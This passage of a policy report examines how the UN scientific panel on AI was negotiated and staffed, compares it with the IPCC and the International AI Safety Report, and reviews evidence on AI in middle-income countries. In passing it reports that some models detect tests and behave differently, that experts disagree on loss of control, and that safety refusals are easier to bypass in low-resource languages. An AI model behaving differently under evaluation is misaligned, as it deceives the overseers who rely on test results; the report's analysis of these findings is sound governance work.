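The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) copied much of this design, including line-by-line approval of summaries. It differs most in how it chooses topics. Governments can request an assessment, and other organisations can suggest one. According to IPBES's guide, a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau then rank the proposals by scientific and policy relevance, and the member governments decide which to fund. A similar system for AI would let Kenya or Peru request a study of a problem that frontier developers have little reason to investigate.

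Governments also have more control over who writes the reports. Under the procedures that IPBES members adopted in 2015 and have since amended, at least 80% of the selected experts must be government nominees. Scientific organisations and other stakeholders can nominate the rest. Government nomination can help a capable scientist who is little known abroad, but it also lets a government pass over its critics.

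IPBES assessments take about three years, and some follow a faster route with one round of outside review instead of two. An assessment of how to monitor biodiversity took this route, with a nine-week review starting in November 2025, according to Oppla's *External review of the IPBES monitoring assessment* (2025).

The platform also set out to use indigenous and local knowledge, much of which has never appeared in a journal. In 2015, its members had not yet written the procedure for doing so. The closest equivalent for AI might be what nurses, teachers and farmers notice when they use a system every day.

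### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report was the main scientific assessment of advanced AI before the UN Panel began work. It grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, two weeks before an international AI summit in New Delhi. More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition, which runs to 220 pages and cites 1,451 references, according to Fattahi.

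An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, gives technical feedback on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the content. A Kenyan nominee can therefore point out that a draft overlooks evidence from East Africa, but cannot insist on a new chapter or remove a finding that embarrasses the Kenyan government. Governments do not hold a final session to approve the text, and nominating a panel member does not commit a government to the conclusions.

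Ten of the countries with nominees on the first edition's advisory panel were middle-income at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Türkiye and Ukraine. Rwanda, a low-income country, also had one. Most of the world's large developing countries were represented, but most of the roughly one hundred middle-income economies were not. The report is weaker on legitimacy than on credibility, both because of that gap and because one rich country started it and still runs its secretariat.

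Its subject is also narrower than many importing governments would like. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, but a ministry deciding whether to put a chatbot in its schools also needs to know whether children learn more with the chatbot.

The 2026 edition reports where experts disagree widely. Their opinions on whether people could lose control of AI systems within several years range from implausible to likely. Bengio defended this approach at a UN session in February 2026. He said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing results, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). He wants an assessment to separate strong evidence from clues, but to report the clues too when the possible harm is catastrophic. A minister who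 receives such a wide range of opinions still has to decide how much to spend on precautions.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

Supporters of the IPCC's method argue that governments use findings they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then its chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of its latest report because all of them had approved it. Once a government has accepted a sentence, its diplomats find it harder to dispute it in climate talks. De Pryck, who attended IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, adds that most government comments make the summaries clearer, and some make overly theoretical passages more concrete.

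Critics reply that a text every government can accept will be less informative. In 2014 delegates fought over whether the summary on cutting emissions should include a graph that grouped countries by income. The graph mattered for the coming Paris negotiations, and several governments opposed including it. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. Authors may also censor themselves earlier, when they learn from government comments which statements will cause trouble.

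Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Approval did not bind the United States in 2018. It joined the consensus on a summary about 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the climate talks. But approval mainly weakens the summary, since governments do not edit the chapters behind it. Authors also have some power. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two camps reached agreement the next day.

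Line-by-line approval also gives states unequal influence. Every state can object, but De Pryck found that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion. A ministry that can send only one delegate cannot follow several parallel groups late into the night. The IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa ran past its scheduled end, which caused difficulties for small delegations that had to go home, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

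That meeting also showed that governments can delay scientific reports without changing the text. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts that they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the next three reports. The scientists in charge had proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action, but India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others wanted two of them in 2029.

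Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Some countries argue that their researchers struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Other participants suspect that the calls for delay are a stalling tactic, since major oil producers are among the most vocal in making them. Poorer countries also disagree among themselves. The group of least developed countries warned that delay would make the reports less useful, and Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave more support.

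The governments also left Addis Ababa without agreeing a budget, nine months after the United States, the IPCC's largest funder, quit. In December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Removing line-by-line approval would not have prevented this dispute, because it concerned money and dates. A body with a fixed publication date and several years of funding would be better protected from such disputes.

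The case for having governments approve an assessment's text is weaker for AI than for climate. The main benefit of approval is that it stops governments from reopening the science during treaty talks, and no worldwide AI treaty is under negotiation. The delay also matters more because AI changes faster. Governments can gain much of the same ownership by proposing questions, nominating authors and commenting on drafts, which an understaffed ministry can do more easily than spend a week negotiating wording. They would lose the power to delete a finding, but few middle-income countries are well placed to use it.

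### Evidence that companies hold, and that ages within months

Climate scientists rely heavily on satellites and weather stations run by public agencies. Much of the evidence on frontier AI, including training data, internal test results and records of misuse, belongs to the companies that sell the technology. IPCC authors can use unpublished material if reviewers can see it, but a similar rule for AI would achieve little when a developer refuses to share the material. Assessors can then only report that the evidence is missing, which governments may mistake for evidence that the risk is small.

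Oweke points out that industry funds much of the published research, which favours commercial applications over the study of effects on society. Even a panel of entirely independent scientists would have to work from that literature. According to the 2026 safety report, some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, so an honest summary of published tests could still mislead readers.

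Assessments of AI also need frequent updating because the field changes quickly. A six-year cycle like the IPCC's, started at the Bletchley summit, would not deliver its report until November 2029. Even an annual report dates quickly. The February 2026 edition put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million, and a few months later the UN Panel put users of conversational AI at more than a billion. The two counts may not cover the same systems, but a ministry planning from the older one could badly underestimate how many people are exposed. Partly for this reason, Bengio's team published two short updates between its first and second editions.

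Bengio noted that studies involving people take months, while AI capabilities continue to advance. By the time researchers have followed a class of pupils through a school year, the developer may have replaced the chatbot the pupils used. Assessors can partly address this by concentrating on questions whose answers are likely to hold for later models, such as whether pupils learn less when a chatbot does their homework.

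Medical assessments have sometimes been done faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Soumya Swaminathan, then chief scientist of the World Health Organization, and her colleagues reviewed a couple of hundred publications a day. She told the same UN session that some of the organisation's recommendations suited rich countries but did not work in low-income ones. An AI panel that publishes every few months could make the same mistake if only scientists with paid research time and large staffs can keep up. Kimutai's objection therefore applies to AI as well. The remedy is probably closer to Zambia's than to a slower timetable, and would involve paying authors from poorer countries for their time and not asking them to review several drafts at once.

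## How the UN scientific panel on AI was negotiated and built

Diplomats at the United Nations spent the first eight months of 2025 arguing over how closely a new AI panel should follow the design of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Developing countries wanted a plenary of governments at the top, like the IPCC's, while richer countries wanted to keep governments out. The Panel they created has no government plenary, and it started work without rules of procedure because its founders could not agree on any.

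In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which member states promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Compact left practical questions for later, including who would choose the scientists and what part governments would play. The Assembly's president asked ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica, a G77 country, and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain to broker agreement on these questions. Their first paper, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), suggested a panel of independent experts, with open nominations and a committee to oversee the selection.

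### What the G77 asked for

Iraq, which spoke for the G77 that year, set out the bloc's design for the Panel in February 2025. The Group of 77 (2025) wanted a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states. Independent scientists would write the assessments in working groups, with a nomination and review process like the IPCC's. The bloc also wanted the Panel to commission new studies where evidence was missing, particularly on developing countries, and to publish a quarterly research digest.

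In March the Group of 77 rejected the selection committee as unnecessary, because under its own plan states would elect the officers. It asked for fellowships or training programmes for the Global South and for full openness about funding. It argued that the Panel needed separate roles for states and scientists to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Neither statement asked for a right to approve the text of reports, though a body modelled on the IPCC could easily have included one.

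Oweke, the bloc's former negotiator, recalls a much more modest demand than a plenary with an elected bureau. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he writes that developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. The bloc may have lowered its demands during the talks, and it later said it had shown considerable flexibility. Oweke may also be describing his own side's position favorably.

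According to Oweke, richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Denmark, speaking for the European Union when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said more mildly that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) quotes Iran's demand that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and adds that other governments quietly agreed. That demand helps to explain the worry about government influence, because a government with such authority could keep its critics off the Panel.

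Both sides were concerned with legitimacy, and each was right about some of the Panel's future readers. The G77 thought governments would trust a body they helped run, while the Europeans thought nobody would trust a scientific body that governments could steer.

### How the drafts changed

The two ambassadors published a first full text, known as the zero draft, in March 2025, then five revisions before the final version. The table tracks the two most disputed questions through most of these versions. Details of the early texts come from two summaries by CADE, a project that follows digital policy: *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

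| Text | Who would choose the experts | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 | Elect 40 advisers, who would contribute to the experts' reports |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A 20-member committee would appoint 40 | Elect half the committee; discuss the Panel's work in a plenary twice a year |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General would propose 40 and the General Assembly would appoint them | Nominate candidates; give their views once a year |
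| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts of one nationality | Nominate candidates; give their views up to twice a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, with at most two from one institution and no limit by nationality | Give their views up to twice a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with at most two of one nationality or from one institution | Nominate candidates; give their views up to twice a year |

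The zero draft tried to give each side a committee. The Secretary-General's 20 experts would control the reports, and the 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly would only contribute to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar compromise, in which experts would draft the annual report and an advisory council could review it.

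Revision 1 came closest to the G77's plan. It included a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would discuss the Panel's work and give it input. Three weeks later, a new text dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that this text contained "bridging proposals" for the areas where they diverged. They bridged the gap mainly by deleting what the two sides disagreed about. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the text now gave fewer details about the Panel than earlier versions.

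Hardly anyone was satisfied with the draft. The G77 said it could not support it, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group. Global Partners Digital also disliked the draft because it thought states now had too much control over appointments. It had welcomed the independent committee, and it wanted people outside government to help choose the scientists. Civil society groups had little chance to press the point. Rahimi-Midani counts two invitations to them in eight months, each for a couple of hours, while governments held the rest of the talks behind closed doors.

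The later drafts dealt with smaller points, some of which matter a great deal to middle-income countries. Revision 4 removed the reference to nominations by states and the limit on members of the same nationality. Without that limit, the Secretary-General could have filled many seats from the few countries where most leading AI researchers work. Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put this version under a silence procedure, which meant that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. A delegation presumably objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August, and the final resolution restored both provisions.

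### What resolution 79/325 contains

The General Assembly adopted the negotiated text by consensus on 26 August 2025. The four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers both the Panel and the Global Dialogue. It gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries or employers.

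The Panel's main product is an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. It can also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Oweke points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. That may be a reasonable trade-off for speed, but an official who reads only the latest brief should know this.

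The Panel's reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can tell governments, for example, that a popular safety test poorly predicts how a model behaves in a hospital, but it cannot tell them to ban models that fail the test. Military uses of AI are outside its mandate. Global Partners Digital warned that this might also exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses, such as surveillance tools.

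Members elect two co-chairs, only one of whom may come from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. Members can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The resolution does not require the Panel to act on those views or to send governments a draft.

The G77 got the developing-country co-chair, consideration of states' nominations and a promise that donations to the Panel would be public. It lost the plenary, the elected bureau and the Panel's power to commission studies. The Panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research, a limit that could matter as much as the loss of the plenary. If no researcher has tested how a medical chatbot performs in Wolof, the Panel can report the gap but has no mandate to fund a study. The resolution encourages UN agencies to use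 the Panel's work when they help countries build capacity, but it contains no fellowship programme.

At the adoption, the Group of 77 joined the consensus and thanked Kenya for representing it throughout the negotiation. It also warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to give up its main priorities, above all capacity building.

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The Secretary-General's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and roughly one in 65 succeeded. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists the three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended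 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups.

The posts are unpaid, like those of IPCC authors, so they suit a professor with a light teaching load better than a researcher who needs consulting work to earn a living.

The General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026, because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result:

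| Vote | Countries |
|---|---|
| In favour | 117 |
| Against | 2 (Paraguay, United States) |
| Abstaining | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) |

Seventy-two member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, as The Republic reported.

The American representative appealed to sovereignty and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but American hostility matters because the Panel depends on what American developers choose to disclose. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution itself pass by consensus, although it demanded a vote on another text the same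 day.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, a Russian nominee. Its representative said this person managed a leading state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions, creating a possible conflict of interest. The UN's summary of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Three of the four countries that withheld their support are middle-income, so not every developing country shared the G77's enthusiasm for the Panel.

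Ukraine's position shows a drawback of the Assembly's single vote on all 40 names. A government that doubted one candidate had to withhold support from the whole list. But the single vote also protects the other 39, because states cannot reject individual scientists who have annoyed them.

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he can help the two assessments avoid duplicating work. However, governments that hoped for a second opinion on AI risk will get one from a panel he co-chairs.

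### Sorting members by nationality and by workplace

The Panel's members come from 37 countries, according to RFI, the French international broadcaster. If that figure refers to nationality, three countries have two members each and the other 34 have one. Nearly half of the members come from developing regions, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats held a week before the vote.

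Neither number shows where members work. For five members, the table gives the World Bank income group of their country of nationality, then that of the country where they mainly work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is the source for the two Chinese members' workplaces.

| Member | Nationality | Income group | Workplace | Income group |
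|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Canadian | High | Université de Montréal, Canada | High |
| Maria Ressa | Filipino | Middle | Rappler, Philippines | Middle |
| Jian Wang | Chinese | Middle | ZJ Lab, China | Middle |
| Haitao Song | Chinese | Middle | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, China | Middle |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegalese | Middle | Princeton University, United States | High |

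Four of the five are from middle-income countries, but only three work in one. Five people are too few to estimate the share for the whole Panel, but they show that counts by nationality and by workplace can differ. Suppose 18 of the 40 members were nationals of middle-income countries and six of them worked in rich ones. The middle-income share would be 45% by nationality and 30% by workplace.

Whether it is more useful to count Panel members by origin or by workplace depends on what a government wants from the Panel. Dieng was born in Senegal and has founded an organisation that encourages young Africans to go into science. She told RFI that companies use workers in countries such as Kenya to label training data, often for poor pay, and that some of this work exposes them to traumatic content. She is likely to notice when a draft leaves such people out, wherever her office is. But her students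 and computing power are at Princeton, and her post gives Senegal no laboratory. The count by workplace is therefore more useful to a government that hopes the Panel will strengthen its own country's institutions.

The resolution limits how many members may share a nationality or an institution, but not how many may work in one country. Those limits alone would allow all 40 members to work in the United States, at 20 universities and companies, as long as no more than two shared a nationality. The separate requirement of geographical balance should prevent such an extreme result if the Secretary-General applies it to where people work as well as where they come from.

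"Developing regions" is also a wider category than "middle-income". The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) names an Emirati panel member, Tuka AlHanai. She would count towards a developing-country total because the United Arab Emirates belongs to the G77, but the country is high-income and has far more money for AI than the Philippines or Senegal.

### How independent the Panel is from governments and companies

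Governments have no formal way to change a finding, because they do not approve the reports and the members do not take instructions from them. However, the resolution excludes only employees of the UN system, so national officials can serve. In a UN profile, Minkara lists government among the members' fields. Serving in a "personal capacity" gives less independence to an official whose minister can dismiss her than to a tenured professor. The resolution also leaves open whether members can serve a second term, and members who want one have some reason to stay on good terms with the states that appoint the Panel.

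Almost all delegations agreed that the Panel needed protection from technology companies. But Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the Panel, whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Some of these firms are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. No institution can have more than two members, so the four must come from at least two firms.

The count leaves out other ties. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he moved to ZJ Lab, and academics may depend on company grants or computing credits. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, so he too has a professional stake in some of the questions before the Panel. One argument for including company scientists is that they know things about training and testing that outsiders can only guess at, though this knowledge helps the Panel less if a confidentiality agreement stops them from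 sharing it.

Disclosure of interests is the main safeguard. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next version, published on 24 June, made disclosure compulsory but described conflicts more loosely, without those three adjectives. The final resolution keeps both changes. Candidates must declare their interests when they are nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date.

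Declaring an interest does not bar a member from working on the related subject. The resolution does not require the Panel to publish declarations, and it names nobody to judge them. A member who works for a cloud company could declare that job and then draft the passage on whether governments should rely on foreign clouds without breaking any rule in the resolution. A reader in Nairobi might want to know who wrote that passage before using it to plan a purchase of cloud services.

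### The secretariat and the donors

Governments also wanted to limit the United Nations' influence over the Panel. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over mandates and give governments self-interested advice. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide logistics and leave the substance to the scientists. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

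The zero draft had named that office, ITU and UNESCO as sources of support. Negotiators removed all three names in Revision 2, and the final resolution refers only to the UN system as a whole, including a working group of its agencies. Yet Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, and the same office coordinate the secretariat that Guterres set up, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies also reviewed the candidates.

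According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the science, and no UN body reviews or approves the findings. But the secretariat can provide "substantive" support if the Panel asks for it, which goes beyond the logistics that governments had in mind. Oweke notes that the 40 members mostly meet online and that few of them know how the UN works. Since they are also busy and unpaid, they will probably let the staff prepare agendas, summaries and perhaps first drafts, which could give the staff real influence that no one planned.

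The Panel also depends partly on voluntary contributions, since the resolution provides no new budget and the secretariat has to work "within existing resources". According to Fudan University, the donors named in the Panel's first report include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Spain had also brokered the resolution and offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Nothing suggests that these donors have tried to influence the findings. However, if rich countries lost interest and stopped contributing, the Panel could lose its travel budget, which would affect members from poorer countries first.

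The resolution also encourages private companies to contribute, so an AI developer could legally help pay for an assessment of its own industry. Contributions must be public, which would make such a gift embarrassing but would not prevent it. The G77 asked for this requirement in March 2025, and it first appeared in Revision 3.

### A panel that writes its own rules

The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of governments that adopts their rules of procedure. The resolution gives the AI Panel no such rules and does not specify who should write them. Oweke, who calls the text vague and blames political expediency, thinks the task falls to the co-chairs and vice-chairs, five people in all. By contrast, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, the British representative urged them to "agree between themselves" on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish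 the result.

The choice affects what readers can conclude from a report. Suppose 25 members think AI will soon reduce employment in call centres, ten think the evidence is too thin and five think the opposite. The Panel could publish the majority view, describe all three views or leave the subject out. A labour minister in Manila would plan differently after each version. She cannot tell whether a confident sentence reflects agreement among the members or a majority vote unless she knows which rule the Panel followed.

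Leaving its rules open made the Panel fast. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. Two eight-week rounds of outside review, the normal practice at the IPCC, would have taken 112 of those days. Governments that had needed eight months to agree on four pages would probably not have written a full rulebook in time, and some might have used the negotiation to regain the controls they had lost.

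The AI Panel wrote its own procedures, which makes a charge of bias harder to answer. The IPCC can show that its authors followed procedures that the complaining government had itself adopted. The diplomats and experts at the United Nations Foundation's meeting, which Kenya, South Korea and Britain hosted, saw this danger early. They called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making authority, and for a small writing team with a set process for handling comments.

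Bengio and Ressa outlined a drafting process to governments in June 2026, and the Emirati delegation called it "highly impressive". This public explanation partly meets Britain's request. A written procedure that future co-chairs could not change without telling anyone would be stronger.

The resolution allows governments to decide whether and how the Panel continues when they review the Global Digital Compact, at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. This is well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The G77 opposed a review of the Panel in March 2025, but it could now use the review to propose a plenary again. It may not want to, because it has since praised the Panel as an independent and evidence-based mechanism. The United States could use the review to try to close the Panel, but it would need far more support than it had in February 2026, when only one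 other country voted with it.

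## What the evidence shows about advanced AI in middle-income countries

The Panel's preliminary report draws on existing research, most of it from rich, English-speaking countries. Its evidence is therefore stronger on how fast AI is improving than on how AI affects people in middle-income countries such as Nigeria and Peru.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings. Maria Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch briefing that they wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half, with figures up to May 2026. The Panel calls the report a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that few outsiders had commented on it. The next annual report should inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027,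 according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

The findings cover seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Ressa described the contents as "the minimum we all agree on". The members are more cautious in their printed disclaimer, which states that they reached a broad consensus but that none of them has to endorse every point. They do not rate their confidence in each finding, as IPCC authors do, so readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted. They name seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to economic growth and whether existing AI rules work.

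Some figures are also worth checking against their original source. The Panel writes that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions" and cites the UN's trade and development body. The number probably comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, whose count covered only seven non-UN initiatives.

### Where AI has helped

The Panel distinguishes between having access to AI and benefiting from it. People have access when they can reach a model through the internet or a cloud service. But a firm or ministry gains little until it has integrated the model into its work, which takes data, trained staff and often a new way of doing the job.

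In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The patients benefited because an existing care network could treat those with the disease. In a district without an eye clinic, the same software would diagnose patients whom nobody could treat.

An experiment in Türkiye shows that a ministry could mistake a harmful AI tool for a successful one if it looked only at practice scores. Researchers randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practise mathematics without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and worked step by step. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. But students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test, while the tutor reduced this harm.

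Other examples in the report are harder to judge. In one national health app, a locally adapted assistant sorted patients by need with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product, but the Panel names neither the country nor the number of patients. It also cites evidence from 12 countries that aid triggered by early warnings of drought or crop failure helped families eat more regularly. Those families also received cash or food, so the forecasts can account for only part of the improvement.

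Most of these successes come from systems built for one task. The Panel considers such systems easier to govern in sensitive fields because they fit existing rules, for example in medicine. The Panel has less to offer a ministry that wants to buy a general-purpose chatbot. In its November 2026 brief on capacity building, it repeated that the effect of frontier models on whole economies remains uncertain, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

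The evidence on jobs is thinner still. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. For Latin America, the Panel reports that exposure to generative AI is concentrated among educated city dwellers with formal jobs. Exposure means only that AI could do some of a person's tasks, so a labour minister in Manila cannot tell from it how many call-centre workers will lose their jobs. The Panel warns that policy based on the existing studies may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

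### Depending on foreign systems

The Panel writes that countries that rely on foreign models, clouds and data "may gain access to AI while losing practical control". That control includes being able to keep a service running. At the launch briefing, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera said that the US government had withdrawn access to two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored it the night before. If a ministry in Accra had built a service on a model withdrawn in this way, it could not have kept the service running.

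AI safeguards may not suit some countries. The Panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Filters that a developer designed around card fraud in English may not detect it. Such countries also have fewer people to limit the damage afterwards, which is one reason the Panel considers the Global South disproportionately exposed to misuse.

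Governments cannot assume that rules copied from abroad will work. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and company codes. These instruments are fragmented, concentrated in companies, and seldom come with any measure of their effect in practice.

The November brief is more encouraging. Countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, and the Panel says they should choose based on the problem they want to solve. It found that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable investment but attract the least money. For example, a ministry could keep using a carefully checked set of medical questions in Hausa after changing its supplier. According to Xinhua, the Panel also says countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and local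 data.

### Performance and safety in other languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models on a small fraction of them. According to the Panel, even models built for dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies suggest that this performance gap is not narrowing.

Translation errors can be dangerous in medicine. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into or out of the language has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. The Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

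A model that performs adequately in a language can also be less safe in it. Developers try to train models to refuse harmful requests, but if most of the training examples are in English, the refusals may not carry over well to other languages. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text, than in English.

The evidence it gives for this is limited to two conference papers, one by Wang and colleagues (2024) on safety across languages and one by Nigatu and colleagues (2025) on machine translation in healthcare. Only the first deals mainly with safeguards, and developers have replaced their models several times since 2024. The finding may well hold for newer models, but a government would need a new test to know.

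Safety protections can be easier to bypass in some low-resource languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's November *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on a UN website. This wording is more careful than the broader claim about African and Caribbean languages that allAfrica carried, and a better guide for a ministry, because protections that are weak in one language may not be weak in another.

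The Panel notes that tests built with native speakers let countries assess systems in their own languages. Translating an English test is cheaper but introduces errors and misses local problems such as mobile-money fraud. Native speakers can make mistakes too. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic audits of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India. All three found that services that did well on Western tests did much worse on Indian faces and voices. The speech study also found that poorly labelled data could distort the audit.

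More hopefully, a 2026 preprint co-written by Anna Korhonen, a member of the Panel, estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for AI systems to include them. Assessment panels often cite their members' work, but this figure is important enough that someone outside the Panel should check it. Those languages would also be only about one in seven of the world's total. Adapting an open model to a new language can weaken its safeguards, so a developer who improves a model's Yoruba has to test its safety again.

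### Public systems that nobody audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the larger gap is in the systems that already help decide who gets welfare, medical attention or agricultural credit. They define an audit as an independent examination of a particular system, in use or close to it, with documented findings. They looked for audits and similar outside assessments published over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

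The two authors write for Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. Eticas carried out much of the work they count and would gain if more funders paid for audits. The count also leaves out unpublished audits. Still, the authors name the cases they found, so a sceptic can look for others.

Their most detailed case is a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk, which Eticas audited in 2019 and 2020. The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, although officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that the developers chose this one because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to a violation of rights. A child whose abuse never came to the agency's attention could therefore get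 a low score.

The developers reported a performance score of 0.94 out of 1. This measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. It does not show how many children the system misses once officials set a cut-off. The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that level it caught 73% of those who were separated. About three children in every thousand were. Applied to 100,000 children, these figures give roughly the following result:

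| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About one in 23 flagged children was separated, and the model did not flag 81 separated children. The list could still be useful if caseworkers treat a flag as a reason to visit a family, but it becomes dangerous if they read 0.94 as "94% accurate" and stop worrying about children who weren't flagged. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had excluded them from its training data.

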